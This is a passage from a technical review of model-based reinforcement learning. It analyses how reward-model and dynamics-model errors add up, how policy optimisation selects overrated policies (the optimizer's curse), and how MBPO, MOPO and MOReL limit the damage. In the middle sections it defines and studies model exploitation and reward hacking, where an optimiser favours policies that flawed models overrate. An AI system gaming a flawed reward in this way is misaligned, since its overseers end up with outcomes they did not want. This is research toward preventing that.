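The test also used deterministic dynamics and assumed all the constants were known, conditions that are hard to reproduce. For a real robot, L_f is a maximum over all states, so a single joint limit or contact with the ground can determine it.

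### Smoother models can be less accurate

Luo and colleagues describe limiting the model's Lipschitz constant as one way to reduce compounding errors. Timor and colleagues warn that a representation with lower constants may have a larger ε_dyn, so the bound may not improve.

A low prediction loss in latent space means little without the Lipschitz constants that go with it, because the loss depends on the scale of the latent states. For example, multiplying every latent state by 10 makes every prediction error ten times larger. The reward then changes a tenth as much per unit of distance, so L_r falls to a tenth. For a fixed sequence of actions, these two changes cancel and the dynamics term stays the same.

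At the other extreme, a representation can map every observation to zero. The dynamics model is then always right, and the value function has no slope, so the dynamics term vanishes. All the error comes from the reward model, which must predict the same reward in every state for a given action. If the true reward for some action is 0 in one state and 1 in another, ε_R is at least 0.5 and the reward term is at least 50 at γ = 0.99.

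Gelada and colleagues saw this happen in DonutWorld, a small test environment where an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a track. Early in training, their model tended to get stuck near the all-zero representation. It later reached representations that recovered the agent's position from the images, with slightly larger transition errors but much smaller reward errors.

Asadi and colleagues tested the trade-off on two control tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum. They trained dynamics networks with different limits on weight size, which also limit the Lipschitz constant. They then trained policies in the learned dynamics with the real reward function and tested them in the real tasks. An intermediate limit worked best in both tasks. This fits the theory, since a tight limit prevents the network from fitting the real dynamics and a loose one lets errors grow. However, the experiment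 measured only final performance and did not separate the two effects.

Other kinds of regularity cannot replace a low L_f. Timor and colleagues relate their lemma to "temporal straightening", a training objective that makes successive steps of a latent rollout point in the same direction. They prove that the steps are nearly parallel if the step f(z) − z changes slowly with the state z. But straight rollouts can drift apart. If the dynamics multiply every latent state by 1.02, each rollout follows a straight line, but the gap between two rollouts grows by 2% per step. At γ = 0.99, the lemma's condition fails.

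### Success as a step function

All these bounds require nearby states to have similar rewards or values. Asadi and colleagues generated random problems with 10 states and compared the dynamics error with the resulting value error. Wasserstein distance predicted the value error better than total variation distance did when the reward was the state's number, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, but not when the rewards were random.

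Many tasks have a reward that is smooth almost everywhere but jumps at one point. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 per step while a cup is within 5 cm of a target, and 0 otherwise. Every action actually puts the cup 4.95 cm from the target, but the model predicts 5.05 cm. The dynamics error is 1 mm, and L_f is 0 because the result doesn't depend on the previous state. If the cup starts at the target, the real value is 100 and the model's value is 1. Near the threshold, the reward has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no bound based on ε_dyn alone can rule out this error.

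One remedy is to replace the jump in reward with a linear ramp. If the reward falls from 1 to 0 between 4 and 6 cm, L_r is 50 per metre. The cup has L_f = 0, so the dynamics term for a 1 mm error is 0.99 × 50 × 0.001 × 100 = 4.95. With L_f = 0.9, it would be about 45.

But the ramp differs from the true reward. It gives about 0.5 just inside the threshold, where the true reward is 1, and about 0.5 just outside, where the true reward is 0. As a reward model for the original task, it has an ε_R of 0.5 however narrow it is, so the worst-case reward term is 50. The average error can be much smaller. If only 2% of the policy's real visits fall within the ramp, smoothing the reward changes the policy's real value by at most 1, but for the cup at 4.95 cm, nearly every visit falls within the ramp.

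Randomness in the environment can smooth expected rewards and values without changing the task. If the gripper's position varies at random by up to 1 cm as it releases the cup, the probability of success changes gradually with the intended position, and so does the expected reward. Gelada and colleagues make a similar point about Pong. In a deterministic game, the best achievable value would be a step function of the paddle's position, but noise in the controls turns the step into a steep curve.

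Where the value jumps, they suggest using a different distance, such as total variation, which only requires the values to be bounded. This works in random environments whose outcomes overlap with the model's predictions. In a deterministic environment with a yes-or-no reward, neither kind of bound helps when the model's prediction is slightly off.

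## Does optimising the policy make the two errors line up?

For a fixed policy, the two errors may reinforce each other or cancel. Training searches for the policy with the highest predicted value, so an error that raises a policy's predicted value helps that policy as much as an equal increase in its true value would.

### Regret as two value errors

Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the policy with the highest value in the model. Lobel and Parr add and subtract both policies' model values:

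V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The left side is the regret. The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy beats π̂ in the model. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ (amount by which the model underrates π*) + (amount by which it overrates π̂)

Only underrating the best policy or overrating a poor one can do harm. The opposite errors make the best policy more likely to be chosen. If the model overrates both policies by 10, the first term is −10 and the second is +10, so the regret is zero.

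Lobel and Parr then replace both terms with their absolute values, so the regret is at most twice the largest value error of a fixed policy. This discards the signs of the terms. If a reward model adds 0.1 to every true reward and γ = 0.99, the bound on regret is 20, even though the model ranks policies correctly.

With the running numbers (γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.05, ε_P = 0.01), the tight bound on the value error is 52.3, and twice that exceeds the largest possible regret of 100. Errors of this size really can cause a regret of 100. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and stays in the one it picks. The good room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the bad room gives 0. The dynamics model adds a 1% chance per step of moving from the good room to a permanent state with reward 0, and from the bad room to a permanent state with reward 1. The reward model predicts 0.95 in the good room and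 0.05 in the bad one, and is right elsewhere. Counting from the moment the agent enters a room, the values are:

| Errors in the model | Good room | Bad room | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward only | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Dynamics only | 50.3 | 49.7 | 0 |
| Both | 47.7 | 52.3 | 100 |

Neither error alone changes the agent's choice, but together they make it pick a worthless room. For a fixed policy, the worst-case combined value error was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate errors. Regret behaves differently because it jumps when the ranking flips.

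The bound's π̂ term is also easier to check than its π* term. We can run π̂ in the real environment and compare its return with the predicted return, but doing the same for π* requires knowing which policy it is.

### Leaving the data behind

Both models are usually most accurate near the data they learned from, and training moves the policy away from those data. Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma that puts a price on this move. It measures differences between distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. With rewards of at most 1,

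|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ √2·γ√ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2·√ε_π/(1−γ)²

Here ε_m is the dynamics model's average KL error on the recorded data, and ε_π is the largest KL divergence at any state between the new policy π and π_D, the policy that collected the data.

One way to derive the bound is to go through π_D in three steps:

1. In the real environment, switch from π to π_D. The value changes by at most √2·√ε_π/(1−γ)².
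2. Keep π_D and switch from the real environment to the model. The data come from π_D, so the average error on the data limits this change, which gives the first term of the bound.
3. In the model, switch back from π_D to π. The limit is the same as in step 1, which explains the factor of 2 in the policy term.

The same argument can include reward errors. With a learned reward, step 2 gains an extra term, the reward's average error on the data multiplied by the effective horizon. Steps 1 and 3 stay the same as long as the learned rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy term therefore covers the errors of both models when the policy leaves the data they were trained on.

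Keeping the policy term small leaves the policy almost no room to change. Suppose π_D chooses between two actions with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, keeping the term below 10 requires ε_π to be at most about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so the new policy can raise the probability of an action only from 50% to about 50.025%. Any useful amount of training would exceed that limit. The term is also positive when both models are exact everywhere, because it allows for the worst case outside the data. The bound therefore shows that leaving the data removes a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how large the error will be.

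The direction of the error also matters. Suppose the recorded data contain almost nothing about a loading dock, so both models are unreliable there. If their combined errors make the dock look better than it is, policy updates send the robot there more often, and each extra visit adds to the overestimate of the policy's value. If the errors make the dock look worse than it is, the updates steer the robot away. The errors in the states a trained policy visits can therefore be mostly overestimates, even if the models underestimate as often as they overestimate.

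Collecting new data with the current policy corrects the optimistic guess, because the robot goes to the dock and observes the real outcome. The pessimistic guess can persist indefinitely, even if the best real route runs through the dock, because the policy avoids the dock and collects no data there. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in which a new policy may select actions missing from the recorded data. It recommends collecting new real data and running independent physical tests rather than judging a policy by its imagined return alone.

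### The optimizer's curse

Selection can favour optimistic errors even when the data stay the same. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest tends to be too high.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Let w be the alternative with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

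v̂_w − v_w ≥ v̂_w − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b

The first step holds because v_b is at least v_w, and the second because v̂_w is at least v̂_b. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for any alternative chosen in advance is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the winner's overrating, averages at least zero.

A small change to the proof relates the winner's overrating, v̂_w − v_w, to regret. The winner w has the highest estimated value, so v̂_w is at least v̂_b, where b is the truly best policy. The overrating is therefore at least (v̂_b − v_b) + (v_b − v_w). If the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket averages zero. The second is the regret, so the expected regret can't exceed the winner's expected overrating.

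If three alternatives are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten alternatives, it is too high by 1.54. This overestimate shrinks as the alternatives differ more in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three alternatives whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the expected overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and a wrong choice is one or two standard deviations worse, so the expected regret is between 0.27 and 0.54.

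### A hundred policies with two errors each

Now suppose the estimates come from a learned model, and 100 policies all have a true value of 50. For each policy, the dynamics error shifts the model's estimate by a random amount with standard deviation 3, and the reward error shifts it by another with standard deviation 4. Both shifts are normal with mean zero, independent of each other and across policies, and there is no interaction term.

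The variances of independent errors add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an expected maximum of 2.51 for 100 standard normal draws. The model therefore overestimates the winner's value by about 12.5 on average.

Each source contributes in proportion to its variance. The dynamics error accounts for 9/25 of the 12.5 total, or 4.5, and the reward error for 16/25, or 8.0. The reward error's standard deviation is a third larger than that of the dynamics error, but it contributes almost twice as much because a policy is more likely to be selected for its error from the source that varies more.

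Correcting one model therefore reduces the winner's overrating by less than that model's error contributed. With perfect dynamics, the overrating falls by only 2.5, from 12.5 to 10.0, although the dynamics error had contributed 4.5. The reward error's contribution rises from 8.0 to 10.0 because it is now the only error that affects which policy wins.

If the two errors are perfectly correlated, so that a policy with a large positive dynamics error always has an equally extreme positive reward error, the standard deviations add to 7 and the overrating is 17.6. Apart from rounding, this is the sum of the overrating each error would cause alone, which is 7.5 for the dynamics error and 10.0 for the reward error.

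There is no regret in any of these cases, since all the policies are equally good. To get some, let the true values vary too, independently of the errors and with a standard deviation of 5:

| Correlation between a policy's two errors | Overrating, equal policies | Overrating, varied policies | Regret, varied policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 11.8 | 4.6 |
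| 1 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 5.3 |

The model's prediction for the winner is now off by much more than the value lost by choosing it. With independent errors, the model overrates the winner by 8.9, but the winner is only 3.7 worse than the best of the 100 policies.

### Two senses of lining up

Selection lines up the two errors in the sense that both are positive on average for the winner, but it doesn't make them positively correlated. If we repeat the experiment many times with new random errors and keep only the winners, the winners' dynamics and reward errors have a correlation of about −0.7. Winning requires a high total, so a policy with an unusually large dynamics error can win with a smaller reward error, and vice versa.

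A positive correlation across the candidates must have another source, such as shared data or a shared network. Suppose all the recordings show successful deliveries. The dynamics model then has no examples of a robot dropping a parcel, and the reward model has no examples of bad outcomes, so both models' errors will inflate the estimated value of a policy that carries parcels too fast. With a shared network, the dynamics and reward models may use the same compressed state. If that state doesn't record whether a parcel is damaged, the omission causes errors in both models.

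Shared gaps can do damage even if the signs of the errors are unrelated. Keep the average variances from the example, but put all the errors in a few policies that go where there are no data:

| Where the errors are | Winner's overrating |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 100 policies | 12.5 |
| Dynamics errors in 10 policies, reward errors in 10 others | about 21 |
| Both errors in the same 10 policies | 24.3 |

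The correlation between the two errors is zero in every row. The overrating rises because a few policies have very large errors, and optimisation selects the policy with the largest positive one. Most of the increase comes from concentrating each error in a few policies, and a smaller part comes from concentrating both errors in the same policies.

Correlation between the errors of *different policies* has the opposite effect. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler with two equally good alternatives, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, the higher estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero. In the example with 100 policies, a correlation of 0.75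 between the errors of different policies would halve the overrating, from 12.5 to 6.3.

Training compares policies that are mostly small variations of one another. They share many of their errors, so a search through a million policies amounts to far fewer than a million independent draws. Even if the draws were independent, the overrating would grow slowly. With a total standard deviation of 5, it would be 12.5 for 100 policies, 19.3 for 10,000 and 24.3 for a million.

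Policy training improves a policy in small steps instead of picking one from a list, but the geometry is similar. Near the real optimum, the true value is almost flat, so the gradients of the two errors almost entirely determine the direction of each update. Suppose these gradients have lengths 3 and 4. If they are at right angles, a small step along their sum raises the overestimate in proportion to 3² + 4² = 25, with 9 from the first error and 16 from the second. If they point the same way, the overestimate rises in proportion to 7² = 49. Both errors grow in both cases, but faster when the gradients are aligned.

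The errors here are random only in the sense that another dataset would have produced different ones. They are fixed once policy training in the learned model begins, so more rollouts don't average them out, as they would the reward noise that Timor and colleagues studied.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation and ranking the alternatives by the result. Suppose policies are typically worth 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Policy A has an estimate of 62 with a standard error of 2, and policy B has an estimate of 66 with a standard error of 10. The adjusted values are 60.3 for A and 53.2 for B, so A ranks first. If every estimate had the same uncertainty, the adjustment would lower the winner's predicted value but not change the ranking. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. Pessimism, a group of training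 methods that lower a policy's predicted value where the models are uncertain, has the same problem.

### When a model reverses a ranking

The random-error example shows what to expect on average. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any wrong model can avoid ranking errors. It defines model exploitation as a reversal in the ranking of two policies, where, with the same reward function, π has a higher value than π′ under the real dynamics but a lower value under the learned dynamics. Reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues defined in 2022, is the same reversal between two reward functions under the real dynamics.

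The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, there are only three possibilities:

- The model ranks every pair of policies exactly as reality does, including ties.
- The model, or reality, gives every policy the same value.
- The model reverses at least one pair.

The theorem excludes models that assign equal values to some policies whose true values differ but never rank a pair in the wrong order.

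The proof compares the directions in which the true value and the model's value increase fastest at each policy. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the two values must rank all policies in the same order, because each is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

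The result still holds when the search is restricted to policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. It assumes finitely many states and actions.

However, "exploitable" is a weaker condition than it sounds. The theorem guarantees only one reversed pair, which might differ in value by a millionth. It doesn't establish whether training will find such a pair or how much value would be lost if it did.

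Reward errors are more flexible than dynamics errors. For any pair of policies π and π′ whose ranking the learned dynamics reverse, Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a reward function that reverses the same ranking under the real dynamics. It gives positive reward to the states and actions that π′ visits more often than π, and negative reward to those it visits less often. This proves that a suitable wrong reward exists, but not that the reward model an agent has learned is hackable.

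Some reward errors misrank policies in ways that no dynamics error can. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right, in every state, and the learned reward swaps these values. "Always left" then ranks below "always right". No dynamics error can cause this under the true reward, because that reward doesn't depend on the state.

For finite lists of policies, apart from a degenerate case, there is always a wrong but informative reward function that reverses no pair of policies, but the same is not guaranteed for dynamics models. In the counterexample, one policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, another collects 0 at every step, and a third falls between them under any dynamics. Every dynamics model therefore gives the correct ranking, so the guarantee fails here only because errors in the dynamics can't change the ranking, which is harmless to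 anyone using the model.

### A safe horizon

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model can be free of large ones. They count a reversal only if reality prefers π to π′ by more than a tolerance η and the model prefers π′ to π by more than η. For this to happen, the value errors of the two policies must add up to more than 2η, so at least one of them must exceed η. With a perfect reward model, Lobel and Parr's tight bound rules this out if the effective horizon is at most

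H = ½ [1 + η + √((1−η)² + 4η/ε_P)]

With ε_P = 0.01 and a tolerance of η = 5, the safe horizon is about 25 steps, or 22 under the simpler and stricter rule √(η/ε_P). This tolerance is a fifth of the largest possible value at 25 steps. If the tolerance is a tenth of the largest possible value, the safe horizon is only 12 steps. For the same model at an effective horizon of 100, we can rule out only reversals larger than 49.7.

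Any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with the given ε_P. In the example that proves this, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state and another has a 1% chance of dropping it into a dead end. The model has the two actions swapped. At γ = 0.99, the real values are 100 for the first action and 50.3 for the second, and the model's values are the reverse.

Typical models can do far better, or at least less predictably. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare four wrong models of a three-state problem at γ = 0.9, where values can't exceed 10:

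| Effect of the model | ε_P | Largest tolerance at which a reversal occurs | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all policies the same value | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Keeps the ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Reverses some pairs | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Reverses some pairs | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model with the largest error causes much smaller reversals than the one with an error of 0.64, so ε_P is a poor guide to ranking errors. The examples are hand-picked and the policies differ in only one parameter, so we can't use the table to judge how common each case is.

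The definitions and the safe horizon vary one component at a time. The safe horizon is easy to extend to both errors. With ε_R = 0.05, ε_P = 0.01 and a tolerance of 5, it falls from about 25 to about 23. The definitions are harder to fix. In the two-room example, the learned dynamics are not exploitable under the true reward, and the learned reward is not hackable under the real dynamics. Both models would therefore pass an audit that tested each against a perfect version of the other, but an agent using them together would still enter the worthless room.

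### How well do real models rank policies?

A model doesn't need accurate values to rank policies correctly. Ariq and Ahmad subtract the real-visit identity for one policy from the identity for another. For policies π and μ, this gives

(V^π − V^μ) − (V̂^π − V̂^μ) = (b_π − b_μ)/(1−γ)

The residual is the combined one-step effect of the reward and dynamics errors. Here b_π is its average over π's visits in the real environment, and b_μ is the same average for μ. Only the difference between these averages matters, so the regret is zero if the chosen and best policies have the same average residual, however wrong both value estimates are.

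Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the two policies' residuals in every state are within 0.001 of a common pattern that varies between 0.19 and 0.21, and that the policies' visit distributions are a total variation distance of 0.1 apart. The model then underestimates each policy's value by about 20, but Ariq and Ahmad's bound on the error in the difference between the two values is (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1)/0.01 = 0.4. The model therefore ranks the two policies correctly if its values for them differ by more than 0.4.

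They tested ranking on two simulated control tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. For each task they trained 45 policies, using three algorithms, three random seeds and five checkpoints per run. They fitted an ensemble of five dynamics models to 500,000 transitions, then compared each policy's average return over 128 imagined rollouts of 500 steps with its return over 50 real episodes.

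The rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the model reversed roughly 2% and 10% of the 990 pairs. On the walker task, it reversed 4.4% of the pairs from the same training run and 19.1% of the pairs from different seeds, as expected if related policies share their errors. The cheetah results fit this explanation less well, because errors cancelled slightly less within a run than between runs.

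A method can rank policies well overall and still put a poor one first. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidates from 8 to 32, the normalised regret of the top-ranked policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on the walker task, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. On the cheetah task, regret was already tiny with 8 candidates and fell further with 32.

They then gave ten policies per task another 500 gradient steps inside the frozen model. This lowered real return by an average of 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker. Predicted return also fell, by 4.6 and 17.5, whereas in the usual account of exploitation it rises. The model's predictions therefore left out much of the loss in real return. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted return hardly moved, from 372 to 373.

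This is a small preprint, and its description of the stress test is incomplete. The 45 cheetah policies had real returns between 40 and 116, so a return of 329 must be on another scale, which Ariq and Ahmad don't explain. If that policy is one of the ten and its returns are on the same scale as the averages, it accounts for about 80% of the average loss on its task. They also don't say whether the reward was learned. The results are decent evidence that a model can rank existing policies well and still fail to detect when further training ruins one, but they don't tell us anything about whether reward and dynamics errors line up.

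There is little evidence on that point. The closest comes from *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a method that uses gradients to choose actions with high predicted returns. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little over three seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the prediction horizon is short and the agent replans at every step. But the difference could also be small because the dynamics and reward errors cancel, and the comparison covers only one task.

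No published experiment seems to have split a trained policy's overrating into a reward part and a dynamics part. This would be fairly simple to do in a simulator with a known reward formula. The experiment would compute the policy's value with each combination of real or learned dynamics and real or learned rewards, as in the four-value table for the parcel robot, both before and after training in the model. If training makes the errors line up, both parts should become more positive. Repeating the experiment with models that share a network and with models trained on separate data would show how much of the effect comes from sharing.

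## Which training methods keep the combined error small?

A policy's value error is a sum of one-step errors over the states it visits. Some training methods reduce this sum by taking fewer steps in the model or by keeping the policy out of states with large errors. Others fit the model more closely where errors affect value, or measure the remaining error with real data. Most of the theory behind these methods assumes the reward is known, so we have to check whether each method also limits reward errors.

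### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) limits how long the agent follows the model. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) use branched rollouts, which start from a state the agent visited in the real environment and run the current policy in the model for k steps. A learned value function estimates the reward after those k steps.

Suppose the learned final value is off by at most ε_V in any state, and write B for the linear bound on the full model's value error, ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(1−γ)². Applying the model-visit identity to the first k steps only gives

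value error ≤ (1−γ^k)·B + γ^k·ε_V

The first part comes from the k steps in the model and the second from the final value estimate. With the running numbers (γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.05, ε_P = 0.01), B is 104. A ten-step rollout then contributes at most 9.9, of which 0.5 comes from reward errors, and 90% of the final value estimate's error remains. The bound is a weighted average of B and ε_V, so longer rollouts lower it only if B, the full model's error bound, is smaller than ε_V, the final value estimate's error.

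The combined error therefore depends heavily on where the final value comes from. If training fits this value to the model's own one-step predictions in every state, it converges to V̂, the full model's value, and ε_V can be as large as B, so short rollouts don't remove the second horizon factor. They can still help, because the model predicts only within k steps of a recorded state, where its one-step errors are probably smaller than hundreds of steps into a rollout.

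Janner and colleagues bound a related error. The recorded starting states come from older policies, so the current policy might not reach them. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the old and current policies' action probabilities in any state. Let ε_m be the dynamics model's average error, also in total variation distance, on the states that the current policy visits. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound simplifies to

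value error ≤ [γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m] / (1−γ)

The first term accounts for the error from starting in outdated states, and the second for the error from using the model. Inside the square brackets, one more step lowers the first term by γ^k·ε_π and raises the second by ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.012 and ε_m = 0.01, the best length is 19 steps.

In practice, people usually know the model's error only on data from the old policy. To allow for the worst case, Janner and colleagues replace ε_m, the error under the current policy, with that known error plus 2ε_π, where ε_π measures how far the policy has changed. Each extra model step then raises the bound more than it lowers it, so the bound is lowest at a rollout length of k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They therefore measured how fast a model's error grows as the policy changes. The error grew more slowly for models trained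 on more data, and a bound that uses the measured rate can be lowest at k > 0.

However, the best length in this formula also depends on a loose step in the proof. The proof counts k model errors for every state, although a state at step 3 of an episode can have at most three. Counting them exactly gives a tighter bound (this is arithmetic, not a result from the paper):

value error ≤ [γ^k·ε_π + (1−γ^k)·γε_m] / (1−γ)²

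This is again a weighted average, so it either always falls or always rises as the rollout gets longer. A finite best length above zero exists only if the model's error grows along the rollout. The rollout should then continue as long as γ times the next step's error is below ε_π.

A method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) comes closer to this rule than a fixed k by adapting each rollout's length to the model's uncertainty, so that rollouts stay where the model is accurate. Luo and colleagues describe another option, a multistep model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states at once. It doesn't use its own predictions as inputs within that sequence, but the prediction task is harder, so its errors can be larger.

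Experiments on simulated robots support short rollouts. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, Janner and colleagues got the best results by raising k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million. Janner and colleagues also found that the model's predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones, so they saw no sign of the overrating that selection can cause.

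MBPO learns the reward and the dynamics with the same network, but the proof of its guarantee doesn't account for reward errors. The paper's main text includes the reward in its definition of model error, while the proof uses the same reward function in both environments. A learned reward adds an error term of up to ε_R/(1−γ) if the final value also comes from that reward model's scores. Shortening the rollouts doesn't reduce this term because a judge that overrates long answers, for example, does so from the first step.

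### A penalty that covers both errors

Short rollouts work best when the agent keeps collecting real data, which corrects the model in the states the policy visits. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset. For this setting, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimism by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain.

Their guarantee assumes a known reward, but the same proof works for both errors. Let u(s, a) be the penalty, and write Ṽ^π for the value of policy π in the model when the reward is R̂ − u. The penalty is admissible if, for every state, action and policy,

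u ≥ |R̂ − R| + γ|(P̂ − P)V^π|

The right-hand side is the most that one visit can contribute to the value error in the model-visit identity. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The model overrates π by at most the sum of these contributions over π's visits in the model. The penalties add up over the same visits, so Ṽ^π ≤ V^π for every policy.
2. The model can also underrate π by the same amount before the penalty lowers the value further. If U(π) is the total discounted penalty that π collects in the model, then Ṽ^π ≥ V^π − 2U(π).
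3. Training picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised value, so V^π̂ ≥ Ṽ^π̂ ≥ Ṽ^π* ≥ V^π* − 2U(π*).

The regret is therefore at most 2U(π*). The ordinary regret bound also includes the model's overestimate of π̂'s value, which tends to be large because planning favors policies whose value the model overestimates. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jamieson proves that the same difference holds for models built by counting transitions. The bound for planning in the estimated model depends on the uncertainty along the paths of both the best policy and the chosen one, and pessimism removes the dependence on the chosen policy.

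Nobody knows V^π in advance, so a usable penalty replaces it with its range. If e_R and e_P are upper limits on the reward and transition errors for a particular state and action, then

u = e_R + γe_P/(1−γ)

is admissible. At e_R = 0.05, e_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 1.04 per step, more than the largest possible reward. If the errors are that large everywhere, the guarantee is worthless. But suppose the best policy's rollouts in the model stay where the errors are at most 0.001 and 0.0001. The penalty there is 0.0109 per step and the regret is at most 2.2, even if both models are completely wrong elsewhere. Pessimism thus replaces the maximum errors ε_R and ε_P with the errors along a good policy's path.

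Suppose the penalty covers only transition errors. A robot can work at desk A, where the true reward is 0.6 per step, or at desk B, where it is 0. The dynamics model is exact at both desks. The reward model is right about A but predicts 0.9 at B, because nobody has labelled outcomes there.

| Penalty | Predicted value at A | Predicted value at B | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | B | 60 |
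| Transition error only | 60 | 90 | B | 60 |
| Both errors | 60 | 0 | A | 0 |

The dynamics-only penalty is zero at both desks, so the predicted value stays at 90, which is no longer a lower limit on the real value. Leaving out the reward error generally adds two terms to the regret bound: the reward error along the best policy's path in the model, and the reward error along the chosen policy's path. Pessimism is meant to remove terms like the second. A dynamics-only penalty can even strengthen the selection of reward errors, since it removes policies that look good because of transition errors and leaves those that look good because of reward errors.

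Published methods treat the combined error differently. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with a learned reward and subtracts a penalty based only on the transition error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general penalty as a measure of model uncertainty that methods like MOPO typically estimate by how much an ensemble of models disagrees.

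Yu and colleagues train an ensemble in which each network predicts the next state and the reward together. Their penalty is a constant λ times the largest spread that any network predicts. This includes reward uncertainty, but only as one coordinate alongside all the state coordinates. An admissible penalty gives a reward error its full weight and weights a transition error by its effect on future value, which a single spread doesn't do. The spread isn't guaranteed to be a large enough estimate of the error, so they tune λ.

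In a footnote, they suggest extending the theory to learned rewards by treating the reward as part of the next state. The penalty then depends heavily on the choice of distance. If a deterministic reward prediction is off by 0.01, the total variation distance between the predicted and real pairs of next state and reward is 1. Multiplying this by γ/(1−γ) gives a penalty of 99 when γ = 0.99. Penalising the two errors separately and adding them, as above, gives 0.01.

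*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version of MOPO with a learned reward. It concludes that the penalty must cover the errors of both the dynamics model and the reward model, and that outside the recorded data it must therefore be comparable to the largest possible value. If the reward is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty for a single visit outside the data is about 100.

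Disagreement within an ensemble also misses errors that all its members share. If several reward models learn from the same raters, and those raters overrate confident answers, the models will give those answers similarly inflated scores and the penalty will be near zero. An admissible penalty needs an upper bound on that bias, which requires checking the ratings independently.

### Ending the rollout at the edge of the data

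A penalty as large as the largest possible value has almost the same effect as ending the rollout. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) build such an ending into the model in *MOReL*. They call a state-action pair known if they can guarantee a transition error of at most α there. Every other pair leads to a permanent state called HALT with the lowest reward. In practice, they train four dynamics models and treat a pair as unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a threshold.

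For rewards between 0 and 1, known starting states and perfect planning, their regret bound becomes

regret ≤ 2γα/(1−γ)² + E[γ^T]/(1−γ)

Here T is the time at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.0001, the first term is 2.0. If the best policy stays in known territory for 300 steps, the second term is 4.9, but if it leaves after 100 steps, the term is 36.6. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the recordings can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case. (Their upper and lower bounds match up to a logarithmic factor.)

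The hard stop gives a looser regret bound than a penalty when a good policy only briefly takes uncertain actions. Suppose the best policy takes one uncertain action at step 10, where the transition error is at most 0.05, and visits only well-known states before and after. MOPO's guarantee bounds the regret from that action at about 9. With a hard stop, the model gives no reward after step 10, and the bound is about 90.

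Like Yu and colleagues, Kidambi and colleagues assume a known reward. Their method can be extended to a learned reward by counting a state-action pair as known only if its reward error is also at most some limit β. This adds 2β/(1−γ) to the regret bound, which is 0.2 for β = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. The known region then shrinks to the data with both reliable transitions and reliable reward labels.

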